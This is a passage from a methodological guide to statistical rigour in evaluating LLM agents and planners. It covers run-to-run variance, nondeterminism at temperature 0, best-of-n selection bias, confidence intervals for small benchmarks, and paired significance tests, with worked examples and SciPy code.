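| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

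The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If two equally good agents each had that standard deviation and ran once, their scores would differ by at least two points about a third of the time and by at least three points about one time in six. Many published improvements are no larger than these differences.

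Results on individual tasks varied much more between runs than the total scores did. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, but it solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts. So in a typical set of five runs, it would solve about 37% of the tasks in some runs but not others. The overall score varies far less because lucky and unlucky results on 500 tasks mostly cancel out.

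By these figures, roughly half of the total variance is run noise. The total is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, and a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11.

The share of variance that comes from run noise depends heavily on the model and the tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran each question 64 times on GAIA, a set of questions for assistants that can search and use tools. On the hardest level, run noise made up about 70% of the variance for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-5. On the two easier levels, it made up about a quarter for GPT-5. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 22% for a Claude Sonnet agent on 87 tasks.

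### Repeated runs on planning problems

Coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls on one task, so their run-to-run variation may not match that of a model that writes a plan in one call. The planning comparison by Corrêa and colleagues can't show whether it does, because each model had only one attempt at each problem.

*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) has more useful data. Each model made three attempts at each of 320 planning tasks in small simulated worlds:

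| Attempts solved | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 67.2% of tasks | 57.2% of tasks |
| 2 of 3 | 11.2% | 13.8% |
| 1 of 3 | 7.5% | 13.8% |
| 0 of 3 | 14.1% | 15.3% |

Run noise is about 35% of the variance for Opus and 45% for Sonnet, by the formula above with the correction for three runs. The standard deviation between full runs would be about 1.4 points for Opus and 1.7 for Sonnet. These values are close to the coding results, although the number of tasks differs. The benchmark's other models show that stronger models don't necessarily vary less between runs.

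If run noise accounted for a similar share of the variation in Corrêa and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total of 245 problems out of 360 would have a standard deviation of five or six problems. A second run would then probably, but not certainly, still beat the best conventional planner's 234. This estimate is rough because the models, problems and temperature were different.

Scores stop varying between runs when the problems are too easy. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), seven models made three attempts at each board, for 960 attempts per model, and three models, including Claude Opus 5.5, completed all 960. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on harder tasks from operations research, which involves making the best use of limited resources. The standard deviation of the agent's pass rate reached 6.5 points within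 one difficulty group.

Results can vary greatly between runs when a model writes one program that then solves many problems. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) had a model write a heuristic, a program that guides a search towards the goal, for each planning domain. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, one version of the method solved an average of 46.7 of 90 tasks, with a standard deviation of 40.4 over three runs. Two runs that solved 70 tasks and one that solved none would give those figures. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 0.55 in the success rate over five runs on maze problems. Solving every maze in two runs and none in the other three would give 0.55.

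All the tasks in a run depend on the same program, so one bad program can fail all 90. The random variation therefore doesn't cancel out across tasks as it did in the coding scores. Adding more tasks would barely reduce this noise, so the researcher has to generate more programs.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. In the coding experiments, however, temperature 0 increased the standard deviation for four of the six pairs of model and scaffold and didn't reduce it for the other two.

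Rounding explains part of the variation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

The order of addition can change between identical requests because of batching. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, repeating the same calculation on the same chip normally gives exactly the same result. But a server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size affects how the server divides up the sums, so the answer to a request can depend on how busy the server is.

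A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model chooses when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model chose "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another run, it chose "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%, and from then on it was continuing a different text.

One study tested models at temperature 0 in 12 setups, covering every combination of two types of graphics chip (GPU), two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, a small reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation with BF16 was only 1.04 points.

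People who run an open model themselves can largely fix this. The serving program SGLang has a mode that keeps the order of the sums fixed, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that fixing the order for one type of GPU doesn't guarantee the same output on another. Users of a closed model can't control the batch or the hardware. Setting a random seed may not help either, since the provider's model in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gave varying output even with a fixed seed.

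Agents that use tools have further sources of noise. Search results change, services limit the number of requests, and slow responses cause timeouts. Mustahsan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per question and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow connection could turn a success into a failure.

Small differences early in a trajectory can grow into different outcomes. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, still within the first 1% of the trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on an issue in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which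 broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

### How lowering the temperature changes the measurement

Even if setting the temperature to 0 removed run noise, it wouldn't necessarily make a benchmark more precise. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature.

Miller illustrates this with true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. Suppose that at temperature 1, its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right on a question where its chance was 70% and always wrong on one where its chance was 40%.

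| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem noise | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Run noise | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total for one attempt | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The total noise stays the same, but all of it is now problem noise. This is worse for a claim about similar questions, because averaging over repeated runs can reduce run noise but not problem noise. With 100 questions, the part of the standard deviation that repeated runs cannot remove rises from 2.9 points to 5 points.

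Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. Suppose a model gives one-token answers, and its chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 varies evenly across questions from one third to 1. Its average score is then 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The effect is more complicated for a long plan or chain of reasoning, and temperature 0 can also lower the score, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. A researcher who wants to know how a configuration performs in normal use should therefore test it at its normal temperature.

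### How picking the best run creates a gain

Run noise becomes a bias when researchers run a configuration several times and report the best score. Suppose a configuration always solves 20 of 100 planning problems, has a 50% chance on another 40 and never solves the remaining 40. It averages 40 solved, with a standard deviation of 3.2 between runs. Its expected best score rises with the number of runs:

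| Runs tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 43.7 |
| 10 | 44.9 |
| 20 | 45.9 |

Taking the best of twenty runs is enough to produce most of the gap between 40 and 47 in this report's first example, with no change to the method. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on R2E-Gym, and the same calculation predicts a best score of 36.7% in ten runs. The actual best was 37.0%.

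The bias favours whichever method the researchers ran most often. That is usually their own, because they keep running it while they fix and adjust it, and may run the baseline only once. If the two methods are equally good, and the new one is run ten times and the baseline once, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest. The best run of the new method will then beat the baseline 10 times out of 11, ignoring ties.

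Giving each method the same number of runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because picking the best run rewards methods whose results vary more. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had models write one Python program to solve all the tasks in a planning domain. They ran each method three times on 17 domains, with different example tasks in each run, and reported both the average and the best run in each domain:

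| Method | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, best | DeepSeek, average | DeepSeek, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimplemented baseline | 37% | 50% | 68% | 84% |
| New method, up to 3 initial programs | 60% | 74% | 82% | 89% |
| New method, up to 5 initial programs | 58% | 76% | 79% | 93% |

With both models, the version with three initial programs scores higher on average, but the best runs of the version with five score higher than the best runs of the version with three. With DeepSeek, the baseline's best runs also score higher than either version's average. Comparing the best runs of one method with the average of another could therefore reverse the result. Stein and colleagues avoid this by using the average for their main claim of 82%.

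Leaderboards can have the same bias on a larger scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies privately testing several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and publishing only the best. In the paper's simulation, this practice lets a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one.

Ranking many entries also favours lucky ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the entries. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

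The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance and report the average of all of them. Researchers sometimes have to repeat a call, but that decision shouldn't depend on whether the answer was right. Corrêa and colleagues, for instance, repeated calls only when they had network problems or hit the provider's rate limits.

After picking a winner, researchers can run it again on the same problems to remove the luck of the chosen run. But the winner may also have happened to suit those problems, and only new problems can remove that advantage. Xu and colleagues tested this by ranking entries on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points.

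## Confidence intervals from few problems or few runs

Reporting the average of all planned runs removes the bias of picking the best one, but the average is still only an estimate. The usual way to show its uncertainty comes from introductory statistics. For a solve rate *p* measured on *n* problems, the 95% interval is

```
p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)
```

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much the score would vary between different sets of *n* problems. The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Statisticians call the resulting interval the Wald interval. For 40 of 100 problems solved, it is a reasonable 30.4% to 49.6%.

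If a configuration solves 20 of 20 problems, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that the configuration is certain to solve every problem of that kind. Yet a configuration with a true solve rate of 90% would solve all 20 about one time in eight. If a configuration solves 18 of 20, the interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1%, but no solve rate can be above 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real scores from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

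The formula goes wrong because it estimates the noise from the observed score. When a small sample contains no failures, the estimated noise is zero, as if failures were impossible.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval avoids this by working out how much noise each possible true solve rate would produce. It keeps every rate that puts the observed score within 1.96 standard errors. If the true rate were 84%, the standard error on 20 problems would be 8.2 points, and 1.96 of those is 16.1, so a score of 100% is just within reach. If the true rate were 80%, scores up to only 97.5% would be within reach. The lower limit for 20 out of 20 is therefore about 84%. In general, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

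```
(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

The centre of this interval is closer to 50% than the observed score is, and neither limit can go below 0% or above 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the solve rate at which a score at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. Its upper limit is the rate at which a score at least as low would have a 2.5% chance. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit is the rate whose twentieth power is 0.025, which is 83.2%. The method guarantees that its interval coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true rate, is at least 95% whatever that rate is, but its intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

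A Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true success rate, given an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. The simplest assumption is that all rates from 0% to 100% were equally likely. After *k* successes on *n* problems, the true rate then has a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

The four methods give these intervals for three planning scores:

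| Method | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% | 30.4% to 49.6% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% | 30.9% to 49.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% | 30.3% to 50.3% |
| Beta posterior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% | 30.9% to 49.8% |

For 40 out of 100, the choice hardly matters. For 18 out of 20, the Wald interval's lower limit is about seven points higher than the others, so it makes the configuration look more reliable than the data justify. The Python library SciPy can compute the three better intervals:

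```
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta
k, n = 18, 20
binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(0.95, "wilson")
binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(0.95, "exact")   # Clopper-Pearson
beta(1 + k, 1 + n - k).interval(0.95)
```

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated benchmarks, where the true solve rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems), or 80,000 sets in all. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate (their coverage). Repeating the experiment with five random seeds changed coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

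With 100 problems, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. They did much worse with fewer problems. When a method solves none or all of the problems, the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Every possible score is equally likely in this simulation, so this happens in half of all results with three problems, 18% with ten and 2% with 100.

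The bootstrap also failed. This method draws problems at random from the observed results, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, then recalculates the score. It repeats this many times (10,000 in these tests) and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval. Resampling can't produce a failure that isn't in the data, so if the configuration solved 20 of 20 problems, every resampled set also has 20 successes and the interval again has zero width.

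The Wilson and Beta intervals had close to the right coverage at all four sample sizes. For the Beta interval, this was guaranteed, because the simulation drew the true rates from the distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried other distributions. With these, the Beta intervals were sometimes too wide on small samples, but this excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of problems grew.

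The 92.5% is an average over easy, medium and hard benchmarks. With 100 problems and a true rate of 50%, binomial probabilities give both the Wald and Wilson intervals 94.3% coverage. At a true rate of 95%, Wald's coverage drops to 87.7%, while Wilson's is 96.6%. Wald's coverage is therefore worst for configurations that solve nearly all or nearly none of the problems.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found the same pattern in a separate test. Some of the data were synthetic, with 12 true solve rates from 2% to 98%, seven of which were 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The rest were small random samples of real results from larger benchmarks, with the score on the full benchmark as the true rate. Nominal 95% intervals had this interval coverage:

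| Problems | Wald, synthetic | Wilson, synthetic | Wald, real | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

On the real data, Wald's coverage was nearly correct by 100 problems. The bootstrap's coverage stayed within about a percentage point of Wald's throughout, and Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 problems. Wald's coverage fell to 16.6% at the worst combination of solve rate and sample size, compared with 90.8% for Wilson.

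Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two configurations tested on the same problems. With few problems, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference in solve rates had coverage well below the nominal level. But when the two true rates were equal, the paired CLT interval did about as well as the Bayesian one. Arawjo's later tests included a simple non-Bayesian method, the Bonett-Price interval. Its worst coverage was 91.7%, slightly better than the 89.0% for the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, so paired data don't require a Bayesian analysis.

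### Miller's case for the central limit theorem

Miller recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem because it applies to any benchmark with many questions and scores of finite variance. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that CLT intervals work well on benchmarks with thousands of questions, and neither sees a need for the bootstrap in ordinary cases. They disagree about benchmarks with tens or hundreds of questions. Miller's fictional examples include a CLT standard error for a score of 83.6% on HumanEval's 164 problems. For 137 of 164 solved, almost the same score, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference that would affect few decisions.

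Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't give a minimum number of problems for CLT-based intervals to be safe, since it depends on the situation. They argue that researchers don't need one, because the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large benchmarks. That is a good reason to use Wilson intervals for every simple solve rate. The CLT is still useful for scores that aren't just 0 or 1, such as a problem's average over several attempts.

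### Intervals from a few runs

Suppose a researcher runs a configuration three times on the same 100 problems and it solves 40, 43 and 46. The mean is 43 and the standard deviation is 3. An interval for the long-run average score on these problems is

```
mean ± t · s/√R
```

Here *s* is the standard deviation between runs, *R* is the number of runs and *t* is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. For three runs, *t* is 4.30, so the interval is 43 ± 7.5 points. Using 1.96 instead of 4.30 would give ± 3.4 points.

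The larger multiplier is necessary because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores happen to be close together, *s* is too small and so is the interval. The t distribution allows for this. Assuming that run scores follow a bell curve, the error from using 1.96 is large when there are few runs:

| Runs | Correct multiplier | Interval coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
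| 2 | 12.71 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% |

A normal distribution usually approximates a score reasonably well when the score adds up results from many separate problems, but poorly when a single generated program solves or fails a whole set of problems. For the three Childsnack runs described earlier, the t interval is 46.7 ± 100 tasks out of 90, which is wider than the range of possible scores.

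The t interval also has zero width if all the runs get the same score. It covers only run noise, however many runs there are. For the ten runs of DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the t interval is ± 1.1 points, but it applies only to the 500 coding tasks in the benchmark. The split between run noise and problem noise worked out earlier gives an interval of about ± 3.1 points for similar tasks.

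### Several attempts at the same problem

The results on individual problems contain more information than the run totals. Suppose that in the three runs above, the configuration solved 34 problems every time, nine twice, nine once and 48 never, for a total of 129 successes in 300 attempts. It would be a mistake to put 129 and 300 straight into the formula for a solve rate, which gives 43% ± 5.6 points.

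Pooling the 300 attempts treats them as 300 separate problems. But if the configuration always solves a problem, another attempt after two successes adds almost no information. As Miller points out, several answers to the same question aren't independent draws, so a standard error that pools them is wrong.

To generalise to new problems, the researcher should average the three attempts at each problem. The 100 averages have a standard deviation of 45.5 points. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 4.55 points, so the interval is 43% ± 8.9 points. This interval includes both kinds of noise, because luck in the individual attempts also affects the averages.

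If the claim is only about these 100 problems, the interval should include just the variation between attempts at the same problem:

```
p ± 1.96 · √(w/(n · R))
```

Here *w* is the average within-problem variance from the last section, multiplied by *R*/(*R* − 1) to correct for the small number of runs. Only the 18 problems with mixed results contribute. Each has a corrected variance of one third, so *w* is 0.06 and the interval is ± 2.8 points.

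| Calculation | Interval | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 300 attempts | 43% ± 5.6 | Neither claim |
| Average each problem first | 43% ± 8.9 | Similar problems |
| Within-problem variance | 43% ± 2.8 | These 100 problems |
| t interval from three totals | 43% ± 7.5 | These 100 problems |

The last two rows give intervals for the same claim, but the t interval is wider because it uses only three numbers. The narrower interval assumes that chance affects each problem independently. That assumption fails if an entire run depends on one generated program, or if a server fault affects every answer in the run. In those cases, the t interval is the safer choice.

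Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of pooling on 99 programming problems, with 16 models and five runs each. For the typical model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for a claim about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for a claim about the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the solve rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals from the within-problem calculation were also slightly too narrow, and contained the solve rate for the fixed set 91% to 95% of the time.

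They also give a formula for how much too narrow pooling makes an interval for new problems:

```
√(1 + (R − 1) · ρ)
```

Here ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between problems. Pooling does no harm when ρ is 0, because attempts at the same problem are then no more alike than attempts at different ones. If ρ is 1, every repeat gives the same result, so five runs contain no more information than one. The median ρ in the study was 0.744, which gives a factor of 1.99 for five runs, close to the measured 2.05.

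Since the two claims need different intervals, a paper should state which one its interval is for. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026).

The share of problems that a configuration could ever solve is hard to estimate from a few attempts, even on a fixed benchmark. In the example, the configuration failed all three attempts on 48 problems, but three failures are weak evidence that it could never solve a given problem. A configuration with a 30% chance of solving a problem fails three times in a row about a third of the time. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026)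 shows that such data support only a lower limit for this share. The same is true for pass@k when *k* is much larger than the number of attempts made. A common shortcut treats each problem's observed success rate as its true rate and bootstraps the result. In Ye's simulations of several such quantities, the shortcut's intervals contained the true value too rarely in 41 of 135 settings.

### Many problems from one domain

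Different problems can also be related. All block-stacking tasks share the same actions, so a model that misunderstands one action may fail many of the tasks. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Ignoring clusters overstates how much information a benchmark contains, for the same reason that pooling attempts does.

The clustered standard error corrects for this. For each cluster, the researcher subtracts the overall average score from the score on every problem, and adds up these differences. The standard error is then

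```
SE = (1/n) · √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_G²)
```

where *D*₁ to *D*_G are the totals for the *G* clusters and *n* is the number of problems. If problems in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, their differences have the same sign and the totals are large. If they are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel out and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The two differed most on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio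 was only 1.10, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

All three benchmarks have hundreds of clusters or more, while a planning benchmark may have only a handful of domains. Suppose a configuration solves 43 of 100 problems, spread over five domains with 20 problems each:

| Domain | Solved | Difference from the expected 8.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | +9.4 |
| B | 14 | +5.4 |
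| C | 8 | −0.6 |
| D | 2 | −6.6 |
| E | 1 | −7.6 |

The ordinary standard error is 5.0 points and the clustered one is 14.8. Even the clustered error is too small, because five domains give a poor estimate of how much domains vary, just as three runs gave a poor estimate of run noise. A simple alternative is to treat the five domain scores (90%, 70%, 40%, 10% and 5%) as five observations and compute a t interval, which gives 43% ± 46 points, or −3% to 89%. The negative limit shows that the bell curve is a bad fit here, but the interval's width correctly reflects how little five such different domains reveal about the average over all planning domains.

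Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. With few questions, only the interval from a Bayesian model that accounts for clusters had the right coverage, while the ordinary and clustered CLT intervals did not. The model's two parameters are the overall solve rate and a number that controls how much individual clusters differ from it. The software draws 10,000 random pairs of these parameters and weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed cluster scores. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted overall rates.

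The Bayesian model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. Bowyer and colleagues varied the true solve rates in further tests, and the method still worked well. But they describe no test in which clusters differ much more or less than the method assumes. Five domains provide too little data to correct a bad assumption about how much clusters differ, so a researcher who uses the method should check whether other reasonable assumptions change the interval.

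A claim about only these five domains avoids most of the difficulty, because the differences between them then aren't noise. The only randomness is in which problems each domain contributed, and combining the variances within the domains gives 43% ± 7.2 points. A separate Wilson interval for each domain is also informative. Here it runs from 70% to 97% for domain A and from 1% to 24% for domain E.

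To support a claim about planning in general, the researcher needs more domains. Adding problems to the existing five domains would barely narrow the ±46-point interval, because nearly all of its width comes from differences between domains. The original PlanBench has 885 problems in its block-stacking and logistics sets, but they count as only two observations for such a claim, one per domain.

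## Testing whether one configuration beats another

Suppose two methods score 40 and 47 out of 100. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, but that doesn't show the methods are equally good.

Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so its 95% interval extends about 9.8 points either way, and the two intervals don't overlap only if the scores are more than 19.6 points apart. Requiring that gap is too strict, because one score is rarely very unlucky while the other is very lucky. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, so a gap of 13.9 points is enough for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero.

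*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule for reading such figures. If two independent 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01, and if they overlap by about half the length of one arm, it is about 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two configurations were equal. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking for overlap was a good substitute for a test at the 5% level when the intervals were 84% instead of 95%.

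Neither rule works for two configurations that answered the same problems, because their scores aren't independent and the two separate intervals don't show how closely the scores are related. The comparison needs a confidence interval for the difference between the scores.

### Unpaired and paired standard errors

If the two configurations answered different problems, or if only their total scores are available, the standard error of the difference is

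```
SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)
```

For 47 and 40 out of 100, this is 7.0 points. The difference is therefore 7 ± 13.7 points, or −6.7 to 20.7.

With the results on each problem, a paired comparison can do better. Suppose the 100 problems came out like this:

| | Single call solves | Single call fails |
|---|---|---|
| Revision solves | 35 | 12 |
| Revision fails | 5 | 48 |

For each problem, the researcher subtracts the single call's result from the revision method's. The difference is +1 on 12 problems, −1 on 5 and 0 on the other 83. The standard error of the average difference is

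```
SE_paired = √( ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n )
```

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of problems that only one of the configurations solved, here 12 and 5. This gives 4.1 points, and an interval of −1.0 to 15.0.

The paired standard error is smaller because both configurations faced the same easy and hard problems. If the set happened to contain many hard problems, both scores would drop, but the difference between them would hardly change. In terms of variances,

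```
Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)
```

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two configurations tend to succeed on the same problems. If their successes were unrelated, both would solve the same problem about 19 times in 100. Here they did so 35 times, which makes the covariance 0.162 and the variance of the difference 0.249 + 0.240 − 0.324 = 0.165. Pairing cancels only the variation that comes from shared problem difficulty. As Miller notes, the luck in one model's answers is unrelated to the luck in the other's, so run noise stays in the difference. Pairing can increase the standard error if each method tends to solve the problems the other fails, though that is unusual.

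*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons between open models. In the median comparison, an unpaired analysis would have needed 2.15 times as many questions for the same precision.

Papers often omit the results on individual problems. For these cases, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of a single score. In the example, the rule gives an estimate of 5.0 points, between the paired standard error of 4.1 and the unpaired one of 7.0.

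Results from two configurations can be paired whenever both attempt the same problems, even though their attempts are always separate. Some researchers give up the benefit of pairing unnecessarily. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design neutron instruments, uses Fisher's exact test, which is meant for unpaired data, to compare two ways of running an agent on the same tasks, on the grounds that the two sets of attempts were separate episodes.

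### The exact sign test

A problem is discordant if only one of the two configurations solves it. If the configurations are equally good, each discordant problem is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test, calculates how often fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the discordant problems did.

The example has 17 discordant problems, 12 of which favour revision. Of the 131,072 possible sequences of 17 tosses, 9,402 (7.2%) have 12 or more heads. An equally lopsided split in favour of the single call would have been just as surprising, so the researcher doubles this and gets p = 0.14. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in seven.

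The 83 problems on which the methods agreed don't enter the calculation, so identical scores can give very different p-values. All three rows below are ways to get 47 and 40 out of 100:

| Solved only by revision | Solved only by the single call | Paired standard error | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.9 points | 0.039 |
| 12 | 5 | 4.1 points | 0.14 |
| 28 | 21 | 7.0 points | 0.39 |

In the last row, the methods' successes are essentially unrelated, and pairing gains nothing.

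The exact test can't find a difference at the 5% level unless two configurations disagree on at least six problems, however large the benchmark is. If they disagree on exactly six, the same configuration must do better on all six. The probability that fair coin tosses all land the same way is 2/32, or 0.063, for five tosses and 2/64, or 0.031, for six.

The test is also more conservative than its nominal 5% level, because only certain p-values are possible. With eight discordant problems, a 7–1 split gives p = 0.070 and an 8–0 split gives p = 0.008. Two equally accurate configurations would therefore produce p below 0.05 only 0.8% of the time.

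Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the error rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test wrongly found a difference 2.0% of the time on average, and 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer. They advise against using the exact test at all and prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. The mid-p version's error rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The ordinary large-sample version averaged 4.3% and reached 5.4%.

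```
from scipy.stats import binomtest, binom
b, c = 12, 5
exact = binomtest(b, b + c).pvalue          # 0.143
mid_p = exact - binom.pmf(b, b + c, 0.5)    # 0.096, if b and c differ
```

The large-sample version gives 0.090 here, so the evidence is weak under all three. The choice matters less on larger benchmarks. Kotawala found in simulations with 500 questions that every version had an error rate within about a point of 5%, and that the exact test was only about three points less likely to detect a real difference. The exact test is a reasonable default for someone who wants a guarantee, and mid-p for someone who wants to miss fewer real differences, as long as they choose before seeing the p-values.

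### An interval for the difference

The paired standard error has the same fault as the Wald interval: if two configurations agree on every problem, it is zero. The Bonett-Price interval, which did well in Arawjo's simulations, fixes this by adding one to each discordant count and two to the number of problems. With *u* = (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *v* = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2), it is

```
(u − v) ± 1.96 · √( (u + v − (u − v)²) / (n + 2) )
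```

For 12 and 5 out of 100, this gives an interval of −1.4 to 15.1 points. For two configurations that agreed on all 100 problems, it gives ±2.7 points instead of ±0.

Tango's score interval is a more complex alternative. Like the Wilson interval, it includes every value of the true difference that is compatible with the data. The formula in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an interval from −1.2 to 15.7 points, so the choice of interval makes little difference here.

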